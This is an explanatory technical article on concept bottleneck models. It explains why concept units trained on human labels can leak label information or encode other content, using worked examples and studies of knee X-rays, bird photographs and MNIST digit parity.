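# Why learned representations fail to match human-labelled concepts

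## The assumption that a labelled unit carries the labelled concept

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit holds one number for a given input. The numbers in a layer are the network's representation of the input at that stage. In most networks, nobody decides what a particular unit stands for. Training adjusts all the units at once until the outputs are right, and this usually produces a representation that people can't interpret.

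Some developers decide before training which concept each unit will represent. Annotators record whether each training image shows certain properties that people can name, called concepts, such as a bone spur in a knee X-ray or a red wing on a bird. The annotator's answer is the concept's true value for that image. The developers then train the network so that one layer, the concept layer, has a unit for each concept. People then treat the unit labelled "bone spur" as if it recorded whether the image shows a bone spur and nothing else. This assumption is often false, for several different reasons.

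### Concept bottleneck models

The concept bottleneck model is the best-known network with a concept layer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave it its name and present form. The first part of the network, g, maps the input x to a list of predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second part, the head f, computes the final label from those concepts, ŷ = f(g(x)). The label might be the severity of a patient's arthritis or the species of a bird. The concept layer is called a bottleneck because the head has no other access to the input.

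In 2009, Kumar and colleagues had already built systems that predicted named attributes first for faces, and Lampert and colleagues had done the same for animals, but networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues added a simple way to convert a modern network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a term to the training objective that penalises mismatches between each unit and its concept. The loss in accuracy was small. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 labelled attributes, their best concept bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the same network without concept training.

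In return, people can examine the concepts behind a prediction. A radiologist can see which findings the network detected. If one is wrong, such as a "bone spur" that is really an artefact in the image, she can correct it and see what the label becomes. An auditor can examine the head to learn which concepts raise or lower a grade. A network that predicts concepts only as a second output, alongside the label, offers much less, because changing a concept prediction doesn't change the label.

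Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether users benefit from these models in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, which reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In one study, participants sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and in the other they told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Some worked unaided, some saw the model's label, some saw the label with six detected concepts, and some could also change those concepts.

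In the sparrow study, participants got 73% right without help and 79% with only the label, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the concepts got 82% right, or 83% if they could edit them, both clearly better than with no help. In the email study, every kind of help raised accuracy, from 76% to between 81% and 83%, but showing the concepts gave no measurable overall improvement over showing only the label. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with only the label. People who edit may simply be more careful, though the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

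So the benefit exists but depends on conditions. For the sparrows, the researchers met one of these conditions themselves by choosing photographs in which every concept was visible and checking the annotations by hand. They also suspect that users would lose trust in a model with good labels but unreliable concepts.

### Three ways to train one

Let L(ŷ, y) be the error in the predicted label, and K(ĉ, c) the total error in the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which differ in which of these errors g is trained to reduce and which concept values the head is trained on.

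| Scheme | What g minimises | What the head f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | K(g(x), c) | L(f(c), y), using the true concepts |
| Sequential | K(g(x), c) | L(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | L(f(g(x)), y) + λ K(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time as g |

In independent training, the head trains on the annotators' concept labels, but when the network is in use it receives g's imperfect predictions instead. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training the head on g's predictions, so the head can adapt to their errors. In both schemes, g trains only on concept labels.

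Joint training differs because the label error also adjusts g. The concept supervision strength, λ, sets the weight of the concept error relative to the label error. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels stop mattering and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, a change that makes a concept unit a slightly worse detector of red wings can still lower the combined error if it helps the head name the species. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. On the birds, joint training also had the lowest label error, 19.9% against 24.0% for independent training.

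### Scores and interventions

A unit's concept score is the number it passes to the head. A logit is an unbounded score ℓ, where a large positive value means the concept is almost certainly present and a large negative value means it is almost certainly absent. The function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) maps a logit to a soft score between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability. Rounding the soft score, usually at 0.5, gives a hard score of 0 or 1.

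Concept accuracy is the share of hard scores that equal the human label, but the head often receives more information than hard scores contain. Koh and colleagues, for example, connected it to the logits in their sequential and joint bird models. Two birds with red wings might have soft scores of 0.97 and 0.71. Both count as correct, but the head can treat them differently. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a soft score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it, and that this distance varies with features of the input that have no bearing on the concept's true value.

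An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the label. This changes a number inside the network and doesn't show what causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis very well without causing it. If so, correcting the network's "swelling" unit can improve the predicted arthritis grade, even though causing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis.

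With hard or soft scores, the user can simply replace the unit's value with 0 or 1. Logits are harder to replace because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. The workaround in the original bird experiments was to insert the 95th percentile of the unit's values over the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem is more than numerical. If a unit also encodes other things about the image, the concept's true value does not determine what the unit's value should be, so there is no correct number to insert.

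### What "matching the concept" can mean

Koh and colleagues stated this assumption openly. They wrote that an intervention is valid to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones, and that concept accuracy on held-out data estimates this alignment. (Alignment here means that a unit represents its named concept and nothing else, and is unrelated to the goals of an AI system.) Perfect concept accuracy on every possible input would mean that the predictions align with the truth, but if accuracy is low, there is no reason to expect interventions to have sensible effects.

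The bird models in "Concept Bottleneck Models" got only about 3% of concept predictions wrong. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a skewed validation set can make a model that relies on spurious correlations look better than it is. It also reports a more serious problem, which is that one of its X-ray models got slightly worse when given the true concepts. From this result and a comparison of different heads, the paper concludes that label accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to tell how well interventions will work.

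The assumption has nevertheless persisted. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) attribute people's trust in these models to the use of human labels to supervise the whole concept layer. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) states that reliability depends on whether the bottleneck represents the intended concepts rather than task-specific shortcuts.

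A unit can match its concept in at least three senses. Concept accuracy measures only one of them, whether the unit has the right values (for example, high for birds with red wings and low for the rest). Anyone with labelled test images can check that.

A stricter sense of carrying a concept is that the unit encodes nothing else. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the usual objective doesn't enforce this. The concept error K falls when a unit encodes all of its concept, but it need not rise when the unit also encodes other things. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept objective. In statistical terms, training makes the unit a sufficient representation of the concept, which contains everything about the concept, but doesn't make it a minimal one, which would contain nothing else.

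A unit can also have the right values while drawing on the wrong evidence in the input. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, hold that a wing concept ought to depend on the part of the image that shows the wing. Suppose that in some collection of photographs every red-winged bird is over water and no other bird is. A unit that detects water and ignores the bird will have the right value for the red-wing concept in every photograph, and it need not carry any information beyond that value.

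These failures cause problems in different situations. A unit labelled "red wings" that detects water can be wrong when a red-winged bird lands in a tree. Intervening on it still works well, because the user supplies the true value and the water no longer affects the calculation. When a unit carries extra content besides its concept, the network's labels can be excellent until someone corrects a concept.

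### Leakage in four numbers

A small made-up case shows how a concept unit can carry extra content that concept accuracy does not detect. Let the concept c and the label y be independent fair coin flips, so that each combination occurs a quarter of the time, and suppose the input reveals both. The network has one concept unit, and its soft scores are as follows.

| True concept c | Label y | Concept score | Score rounded at 0.5 | Score after intervention |
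|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The rounded score equals the true concept in all four rows, which cover every possible input, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each row has a different unrounded score, so a head that receives that score can also predict the label. A small non-linear head gets all four rows right, while a head with a single cut-off gets at most three because the label alternates as the score rises.

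Mutual information puts a number on this. Start with entropy, H(Y), which measures uncertainty about Y in bits; a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Write H(Y | A) for the uncertainty that remains, on average, once A is known. The mutual information between A and Y is the reduction:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

Knowing the true concept does not reduce the label's 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(C; Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits, but knowing the score removes all of it, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The extra bit is leakage, which is information in a concept's representation, about the label or other concepts, beyond what the true concept carries. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for leakage about the label as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). The condition for leakage about another concept replaces Y with that concept. Parisini, Chakraborti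 and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, base their leakage scores on the same idea.

If a user intervenes by replacing every score with its true value, the head receives 1 in both top rows and 0 in both bottom rows. Whichever label it gives for each value is right half the time, so label accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, which is chance. This happens even though every concept prediction was already correct and the user only replaced 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0. The percentile workaround would also give 50% accuracy, because it would insert 0.9 for every 1 and 0.1 for every 0.

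Nothing looks wrong until someone intervenes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) argues that leakage in real models is also hard to detect, because it does not directly hurt performance. In its example, a classifier gets "male" right because the unit for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

There is a second definition in use. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) takes leakage to be the information that the score adds about the label for someone who already knows the true concept:

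I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

In the four-row case this is 1 − 0, again 1 bit. The two definitions agree whenever the score fully determines the concept, as here, but they can differ when the unit is a bad detector. For example, suppose the label consists of two coin flips, the concept is the first flip, and the unit stores the second. The true concept and the unit each carry 1 bit about the label, so the surplus is zero, but the conditional measure is 1 bit. However, nobody would trust this unit in practice, because its concept accuracy is only 50%.

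The same four rows show why joint training can favour leakage. Suppose both errors are measured by cross-entropy, the usual error for probabilities, which equals −ln p when the network gives the true answer a probability of p. The leaky unit's four scores have an average concept error of about 0.31, and a good enough head reduces the label error to 0. A pure unit, with scores of exactly 1 and 0, has no concept error, but its head can do no better than chance, which gives a label error of ln 2, or about 0.69. The joint objective is therefore 0.31λ for the leaky unit and 0.69 for the pure one, so the leaky unit has the lower objective for any λ below about 2.25.

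In this idealised case, no finite λ removes the incentive to leak, because scores can be arbitrarily close to 1 and 0 and still differ. With scores of 0.999, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.001, the concept error falls to about 0.0055, and the leaky unit has the lower total loss until λ reaches roughly 125. These scores are also no harder for a head to distinguish if it works from logits. The logits for 0.999 and 0.99 are 6.9 and 4.6, which are further apart than those for 0.9 and 0.6. Independent and sequential training remove the incentive because they don't train g on the label error.

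## Knee X-rays: training for accuracy changes what the concept scores mean

The coin-flip case shows that joint training can favour a unit that encodes the label as well as its concept, but not that this happens in real networks. Knee X-rays make a good test because radiologists graded both the concepts and the label. Researchers can then measure how well a concept's true value predicts the label, and check whether the unit named after that concept predicts it better.

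### The grading task

Osteoarthritis breaks down the cartilage in a joint. Radiologists grade its severity in the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. They look for bone spurs, a narrowed space between the bones, and sclerosis (hardening of the bone under the cartilage). Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-rays of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people with the disease or at high risk of it. Each X-ray shows one knee at one visit, and no patient appears in both the training set and the test set.

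The network has ten concepts, the same five for the inner and outer sides of the knee: bone spurs on the thigh bone, bone spurs on the shin bone, sclerosis of the thigh bone, sclerosis of the shin bone, and joint space narrowing. Each is graded by severity rather than as present or absent. The researchers left out eight other signs, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the X-rays didn't show them.

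Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists recorded the concepts only for people who had a severity grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in setting the missing values to zero. This made it impossible to tell most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees by their concepts, so they merged the two grades, leaving a severity label with four levels, from 0 to 3.

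Because the concepts and the label are all positions on a scale, the networks predict numbers and train on squared error instead of cross-entropy. The results below are given as root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades. An error of 0.4 means that predictions are typically off by slightly less than half a grade.

The joint and sequential models both had an error of 0.418, and the independent model had an error of 0.435, compared with 0.441 for the same network without concept training. In this case, the concept layer did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the network without concept training.

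### What happened when a user corrected the concepts

Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist who supplies the true concept grades. They ranked the concepts by how much each correction helped on a separate set of X-rays, and corrected them in that order. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Unlike the others, one model's error rose slightly when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true grades. This was a joint model trained as a control with λ = 0.01, so a given concept error counted for a hundredth of what it did in the main joint model, where λ was 1. Koh and colleagues conclude that the control's concept layer matched the true concepts less well because training had put too much weight on the label.

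Interventions can also work poorly for reasons unrelated to the concept units. In another comparison, Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head with a single linear layer. This does not change the concept units in the independent and sequential models, because those units are trained before the head or separately from it. Yet corrections helped less than they had with the three-layer head, and the researchers could not explain why. A disappointing intervention is therefore a reason to suspect the concept scores, but finding out what they contain requires a more direct test.

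### Models with a single concept

Margeloiu and colleagues ran such a test on the same X-rays in 2021. For each of the ten concepts, they trained a model with only one unit in the concept layer, keeping λ at 1. For comparison, they trained a head, which they call the concept oracle, that received only the radiologist's grade for that concept.

| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Average of the ten | Error with all ten concepts |
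|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept grades | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Predicting the severity of a patient's arthritis from a single sign leaves an error of between 0.59 and 0.80, even if the sign is read perfectly. The joint models had much lower errors for each of the ten concepts. Their additional accuracy had to come from other information in the X-ray, which could reach the head only through the one concept unit.

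The argument can be made exact. Let C be the true concept, S the unit's score and Y the label. The best possible prediction from C is the average label among knees with that concept grade, and its mean squared error is E[Var(Y | C)], the variance in the label that remains once C is known. Now suppose the score contains nothing about the label beyond what C contains. It may still contain mistakes and random noise. Then knowing S as well as C doesn't reduce the remaining variance, so

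E[Var(Y | S)] ≥ E[Var(Y | S, C)] = E[Var(Y | C)].

The first step holds because extra information never increases the remaining variance on average. So, under the supposition, no head that receives only S can have a lower error than the best head that receives C. If one does, the supposition is false, and the score carries information about the label beyond what the true concept provides. This is leakage by the conditional definition, I(Y; S | C) > 0.

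This works in practice only if the comparison head is close to the best possible one. That is a safe assumption here, because the head's only input is a single concept with a few levels, so the head has little to learn beyond the average severity at each level.

The extra information is harder to identify. A radiologist's grade is coarse, so two bone spurs of different sizes can get the same grade. A unit that responds to the difference in size can predict severity better than the grade does while still recording only bone spurs. Something like this may explain why the sequential models also did a little better than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, although no label error ever reached their concept units. Margeloiu and colleagues treat the sequential and independent results as similar to the oracle's, which is fair for the independent models but slightly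 understates how much the sequential ones differ from it.

Finer grading can't plausibly explain the joint models' errors. If each unit were a more precise detector of its own concept, units for informative concepts should still lead to lower errors than units for uninformative ones. Instead, the errors of all ten joint models were within 0.06 of each other, whichever concept the unit was named after. The lowest error, 0.44, came from the model for a concept whose true grade was among the two least informative, with an error of 0.80.

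The severity grade is a single number, so one unit can hold a complete estimate of it. The error of 0.44 is also about the same as that of the ordinary network, which had no concept training. These units most likely estimate mainly overall severity, whatever their names. Margeloiu and colleagues report only label errors for these models, so it isn't clear how well the units still predicted their own concepts.

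### What the results with all ten concepts add

Using the true grades for all ten concepts leaves an error of only 0.16, which is unsurprising because radiologists use these same signs to decide the severity grade. The zeros filled in for people without arthritis probably also reduce the error, because they tie the concept labels to the lowest grade.

The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, well above 0.16, so the argument from the single-concept models doesn't apply to it. A model that does worse than the true concepts might be leaking or might predict its concepts badly. The joint model also did no better than the sequential one, so letting the label error adjust the concept units had no measurable benefit here. The ten-concept model may leak less than the single-concept ones, because ten nearly complete concepts leave a much smaller label error for extra information to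 remove. Almudévar and colleagues also trace leakage to labels that the concepts don't fully determine.

The figure of 0.16 shows that a suitable head can predict severity almost perfectly from the true grades. Yet the control model's head did worse with those grades than with the network's own scores, because it had adapted to scores that meant something different.

### Why a larger λ doesn't remove the incentive

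In the coin-flip example, training could produce such scores because encoding the label lowered the joint objective for any λ below about 2.25. Scores closer to 0 and 1 raised that limit but did not remove it.

If the correct concept value gets a probability of 1 − ε for one label and 1 − 2ε for the other, the concept error is about 1.5ε when ε is small, while encoding the label still reduces the label error by ln 2, or about 0.69. Leakage therefore lowers the objective as long as λ is below roughly 0.46/ε. With scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, ε is 0.01 and the limit is about 46. For any λ the developer picks, a small enough ε puts the limit above it. Raising λ pushes the two scores closer together but never makes equal scores optimal.

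How much this matters depends on whether the head can distinguish such similar scores. A head that receives probabilities has to amplify a difference of ε, which gets harder as ε shrinks. If the head receives logits instead, the two scores stay about 0.69 apart no matter how small ε becomes. Real training is noisy and heads have limited precision, so a large λ should still help. Parisini and colleagues varied λ systematically and found that leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero.

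The X-ray models use squared error, and for them an equally simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose that severity is the sum of a concept grade c and a remainder r, which averages zero, is unrelated to c and has variance V. Let the unit's score be c + t·r, where t is the share of the remainder that leaks in, and let the head output the score unchanged. The label error is then (1 − t)²V and the concept error is t²V, so the joint objective is

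V[(1 − t)² + λt²].

This is smallest at t = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, half of the remainder leaks into the concept score. With λ = 0.01, 99% of it does, and the unit is practically a severity estimate. Even with λ = 100, about 1% leaks. The optimum is never zero because, for small t, the concept error grows only with t², while the label error falls in proportion to t. This holds even though the head does not separate the two parts of the score.

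The same formula may explain why the control model got worse. An intervention replaces the score with the true c, which discards the leaked information and raises the label error from (1 − t)²V back to V. Real concept scores also contain mistakes, and correcting them lowers the error. In the main joint model, with λ = 1, the gain from correcting mistakes was clearly larger than the loss of leaked information. The control model, with λ = 0.01, had much more leaked information to lose, and the loss slightly outweighed the gain.

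Parisini and colleagues describe how this could harm a patient. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this. A jointly trained model may encode signs of spread in its tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also erase the information about spread, and could not tell this from the concept's name.

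### Training the concept units separately

Independent training removes this incentive. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only one of the three schemes that does what people want from these models: show which concepts matter, predict the label from the concepts alone, and make better predictions when someone corrects the concepts.

The intervention results support this. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted concepts with their true grades, the independent model had a lower error than the sequential and joint models, because its head had trained on true grades. Before any correction, it did slightly worse than the others because its head received predicted grades instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training, which avoids this mismatch, as a compromise.

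On the X-rays, this protection adds little error. The independent model's error of 0.435 is only 0.017 above the joint model's, less than the variation between training runs. Sequential training did not increase the error at all. The loss was larger for the birds, at about four percentage points of accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga found that models trained this way lose more accuracy when many concepts are missing. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared training schemes for detecting defects in manufactured products and found that joint and independent training performed about equally well. The researchers still chose joint training because it was slightly better at detecting defective images. A developer who selects models by accuracy will tend to make the same choice, even when the gain is tiny.

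Separate training can reduce accuracy much more when the concept detectors are weak. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) uses separately trained modules to measure joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis, with 8,260 X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative. Specialists labelled these signs on only 400 to 500 images. The joint space measurements agreed well with manual ones, but the sclerosis detector was not much better than chance, and the bone spur grades were unreliable at some sites.

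Irfan and colleagues then predicted the full five-level severity grade in two ways. They measured agreement with the true grade on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large mistakes count more than small ones. A classifier that received only the measured signs scored 0.63. A network that also received the X-ray, which is the version they intend people to use, scored 0.84. They attribute the gap to how little of the image the measurements capture, but the two classifiers are also of different types, which may explain part of it.

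Their network has a direct route from the image to the grade, so it can use extra information without encoding it in the measurements. The measurements still matter for severe cases, because without the joint space values, the share of grade 4 knees that the network identified fell from 88% to 0%. But when the researchers set all the measurements to zero, overall agreement fell by only about 0.10. Much of the prediction therefore comes directly from the image, and a doctor can't change that part by correcting a measurement.

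Even where separate training loses little accuracy, it only stops the final label from influencing the concept scores. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives two reasons for caution about training on concept labels alone. A detector can still rely on the wrong evidence, such as a blue background that always accompanies wings. Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this in bird photographs, even with independent training. Concept labels can also be wrong, and a network that fits them closely will reproduce the errors. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, two radiologists read each X-ray for joint space narrowing, but only one graded the bone spurs and sclerosis, so the labels for eight of the ten concepts are one person's reading.

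## Digit parity: concept scores carry extra information without joint training

Concept units trained separately aren't optimized to encode the label, but they can still encode it by accident. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with a task in which the true concepts are useless for predicting the label.

### Two concepts that never occur

The task uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and the label is whether a digit is odd or even. The network has two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers left every 4 and 5 out of the training and test images, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts therefore have a true value of 0 for every image. A head that received these true values would get the same input each time, and could do no better than 50% accuracy.

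The network was trained sequentially, so the concept predictor learned only from the concept labels, which were all 0. The head received the predictor's two soft scores and classified 69% of the test images correctly.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits and got 67%. Its head was a lookup that finds the three training images with the most similar scores and takes a majority vote, so the result doesn't depend on a powerful head. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) also found leakage after training the concept predictor on only 4s and 5s and testing it on the other digits.

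Independent training would have avoided the problem here, because its head would have had only zeros to learn from.

This matters for anyone who uses a concept score to judge how important the concept is. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data. Its score for "increased tremors" may predict the diagnosis very well even if tremors and the disease are barely correlated in the data.

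### A score measures distance from a boundary

The simplest concept detector computes a logit ℓ(x) = w·x − b, where x is the list of input values, w is a list of weights and b is a threshold. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs for which ℓ(x) = 0. The distance from an input to that boundary is |ℓ(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The logit's size is therefore proportional to this distance, and its sign gives the side of the boundary. The soft score σ(ℓ) increases with the logit. A deep network does the same with the values in its last hidden layer in place of x.

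In the parity test, every image is on the "no" side of both boundaries, but at different distances from them. The two scores work like map coordinates, so the head can learn which regions contain mostly odd digits.

Lockhart and colleagues built a smaller example with points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the concept is whether a point is in the upper or lower half. Suppose that the detector's logit is simply the point's height. The centres of the clusters then get these scores:

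| Height | True concept | Label | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

This example repeats the coin-flip table with slightly different scores. Joint training encouraged such scores, whereas here they result from where the clusters happen to be. In the experiment, the lookup head predicted 86% of the labels correctly from soft scores and 50% from rounded ones.

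How much information a concept score leaks depends on whether the direction its detector measures also helps predict the label. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this using the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. An image's position along this direction had a correlation of −0.72 with its "is a 4" score and −0.67 with its "is a 5" score, and was enough on its own to predict parity with 86% accuracy. Each score is therefore a noisy measure of a quantity that separates odd from even digits quite well. The 86% applies to the curated subset of digits they used, and the scores might leak less on a different subset.

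The design of the concept predictor also affects how much extra information the scores carry. Another of their examples has two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predict the label with 74.5% accuracy, and the features predict it with 99.3%. A sequential model that passed unbounded scores to its head reached 95.9%, even though its concept predictor was right only 87.0% of the time. It could do this because the scores were a mildly distorted copy of the input plane, and a plot of them still clearly showed the boundary between the two labels. When the researchers squashed the scores to between 0 and 1, the distortion was worse and accuracy fell to 89.5%, although the concepts still meant the same thing.

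### Concepts with no meaning

If the scores work as coordinates, meaningless concepts should work too. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. To create a concept, they gave each of the 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1, added up the weighted pixel values, and labelled each image by whether its total fell below a random threshold. They then trained a concept predictor on these labels and a head to predict parity from the predictor's scores.

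Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts. The soft scores always did better than the hard concept values and approached the 99% that a similar network achieved directly from the pixels. The choice of digits may explain some of this. Because all the weights are positive, each total mostly measures how much ink is in the image, and a 1 or a 7 usually takes less ink than a 0 or a 6.

The general result doesn't depend on ink. If the data vary in only d directions, d logits with sufficiently different weights give d equations that determine the input's exact position. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes a related proposition that a number of random concepts proportional to d is enough to keep the classes separable with high probability. High label accuracy from a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are relevant.

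### A missing concept

In the parity test, neither concept was related to the label. More often, a concept set contains only some of the information the label depends on. Developers sometimes add a unit without a concept label, hoping it will capture the missing information so that each named unit encodes only its own concept.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random numbers, x, y and z, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is 1 if at least two numbers are positive. The network receives seven features computed from the numbers, such as sin(x) + x.

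The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Suppose a head receives only the true concepts for x and y. Half the time the two agree, which settles the label. Otherwise the label depends on z, and the head can do no better than chance. Its best accuracy is therefore 50% + 25% = 75%. The paper puts the ceiling at about 83%, but its own comparison network also got 75%. A positive and a negative example tie only when x and y disagree in both, which happens a quarter of the time, so the AUC is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875.

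A jointly trained model with units for only x and y reached an AUC of 0.999. The information about z had to pass through those two units, and each predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. Both still detected their own concepts well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. Joint training rewards this leakage, as described for the knee X-rays.

The researchers then added the unlabelled unit. Across training runs, it predicted the sign of z with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, from which they conclude that it doesn't consistently align with the missing concept. But nothing determines whether an unlabelled unit should be high or low when z is positive, and an AUC near 0 means a nearly perfect ranking in reverse. With such a large spread, the AUC must have been close to 0 or 1 in many runs. The unit probably encoded z in many runs, with an unpredictable sign, and failed to in others.

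The named units still predicted the sign of z, though, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The AUCs were only slightly lower, at 0.64 and 0.66, in a model with labelled units for all three concepts. In some runs the extra unit also contained information about x and y, so a developer could not simply name it "z is positive" after training.

### Why removing correlations isn't enough

Another approach is to force the units to differ from one another. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed a layer that does this in two steps. It first shifts and mixes the units' values so that each unit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two units are correlated. It then applies a rotation, which preserves these properties, chosen to give examples of each concept the highest average value on that concept's own unit. Any remaining units have no assigned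 concept.

Correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two variables. Suppose unit A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and unit B equals A². A and A × B = A³ both average 0, so the correlation is zero. Yet A determines B completely, so their mutual information equals B's entropy, 0.92 bits. Whitening would leave this pair as dependent as before.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to tell whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned two units with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". In most runs only one of the two units became a good detector, so they examined a run in which both did. The network from that run passed the purity checks that Chen and colleagues had proposed. They then trained a small network to predict each of the three concepts from a single unit. Its accuracy was over 95% for every concept and every unit, including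 the unaligned units, compared with about 83% for always answering "no".

Dependence between uncorrelated units is only part of the explanation. Each unit produces a grid of values, one for each region of the image. The purity checks reduce that grid to a single number, but the full grid can still show the shape of the digit. In this network, the final layer receives only a pooled average of each grid, so the test shows that the extra information is present but not that the head used it. The head's weights were misleading anyway, at 0.874 for "is a 1" and 0.056 for "is a 2", because the two concepts matter equally for the label.

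The researchers recommend penalising mutual information between units instead of correlation, but warn that a unit could still encode several independent concepts. Almudévar and colleagues target the distance information. For a yes-or-no concept, their penalty pulls the unit's value towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Differences in this value between two red-winged birds then count as errors, even if both birds are on the correct side of the boundary.

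### Rounding the scores

A more drastic remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. Rounding keeps the side of the boundary each example falls on but discards its distance from the boundary. In the parity test, every score rounds to 0, so the head receives the same input for every example. Lockhart and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 67% to 50.5%.

A hard score can hold at most 1 bit, but a network with many concepts has many bits. K straight lines can divide a plane into as many as 1 + K + K(K−1)/2 regions, so 20 lines can produce 211 regions, each with its own pattern of 0s and 1s. The head can learn the most common label in each region. This is why the random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues became more useful as their number grew, even in hard form. The effect is strongest when the data vary in few directions, as they do in MNIST. *Eliminating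 Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites the Mahinpei result to counter the belief that hard concepts can't leak. Almudévar and colleagues fairly describe rounding as an ad hoc information bottleneck, since it limits how much information a unit can hold but not which information it holds.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on the definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information soft scores add about the label beyond what the hard scores provide, so by that measure a hard model can never leak. The definitions given earlier compare a model's scores with the true concepts, and by that comparison even a hard model's scores can carry extra information about the label.

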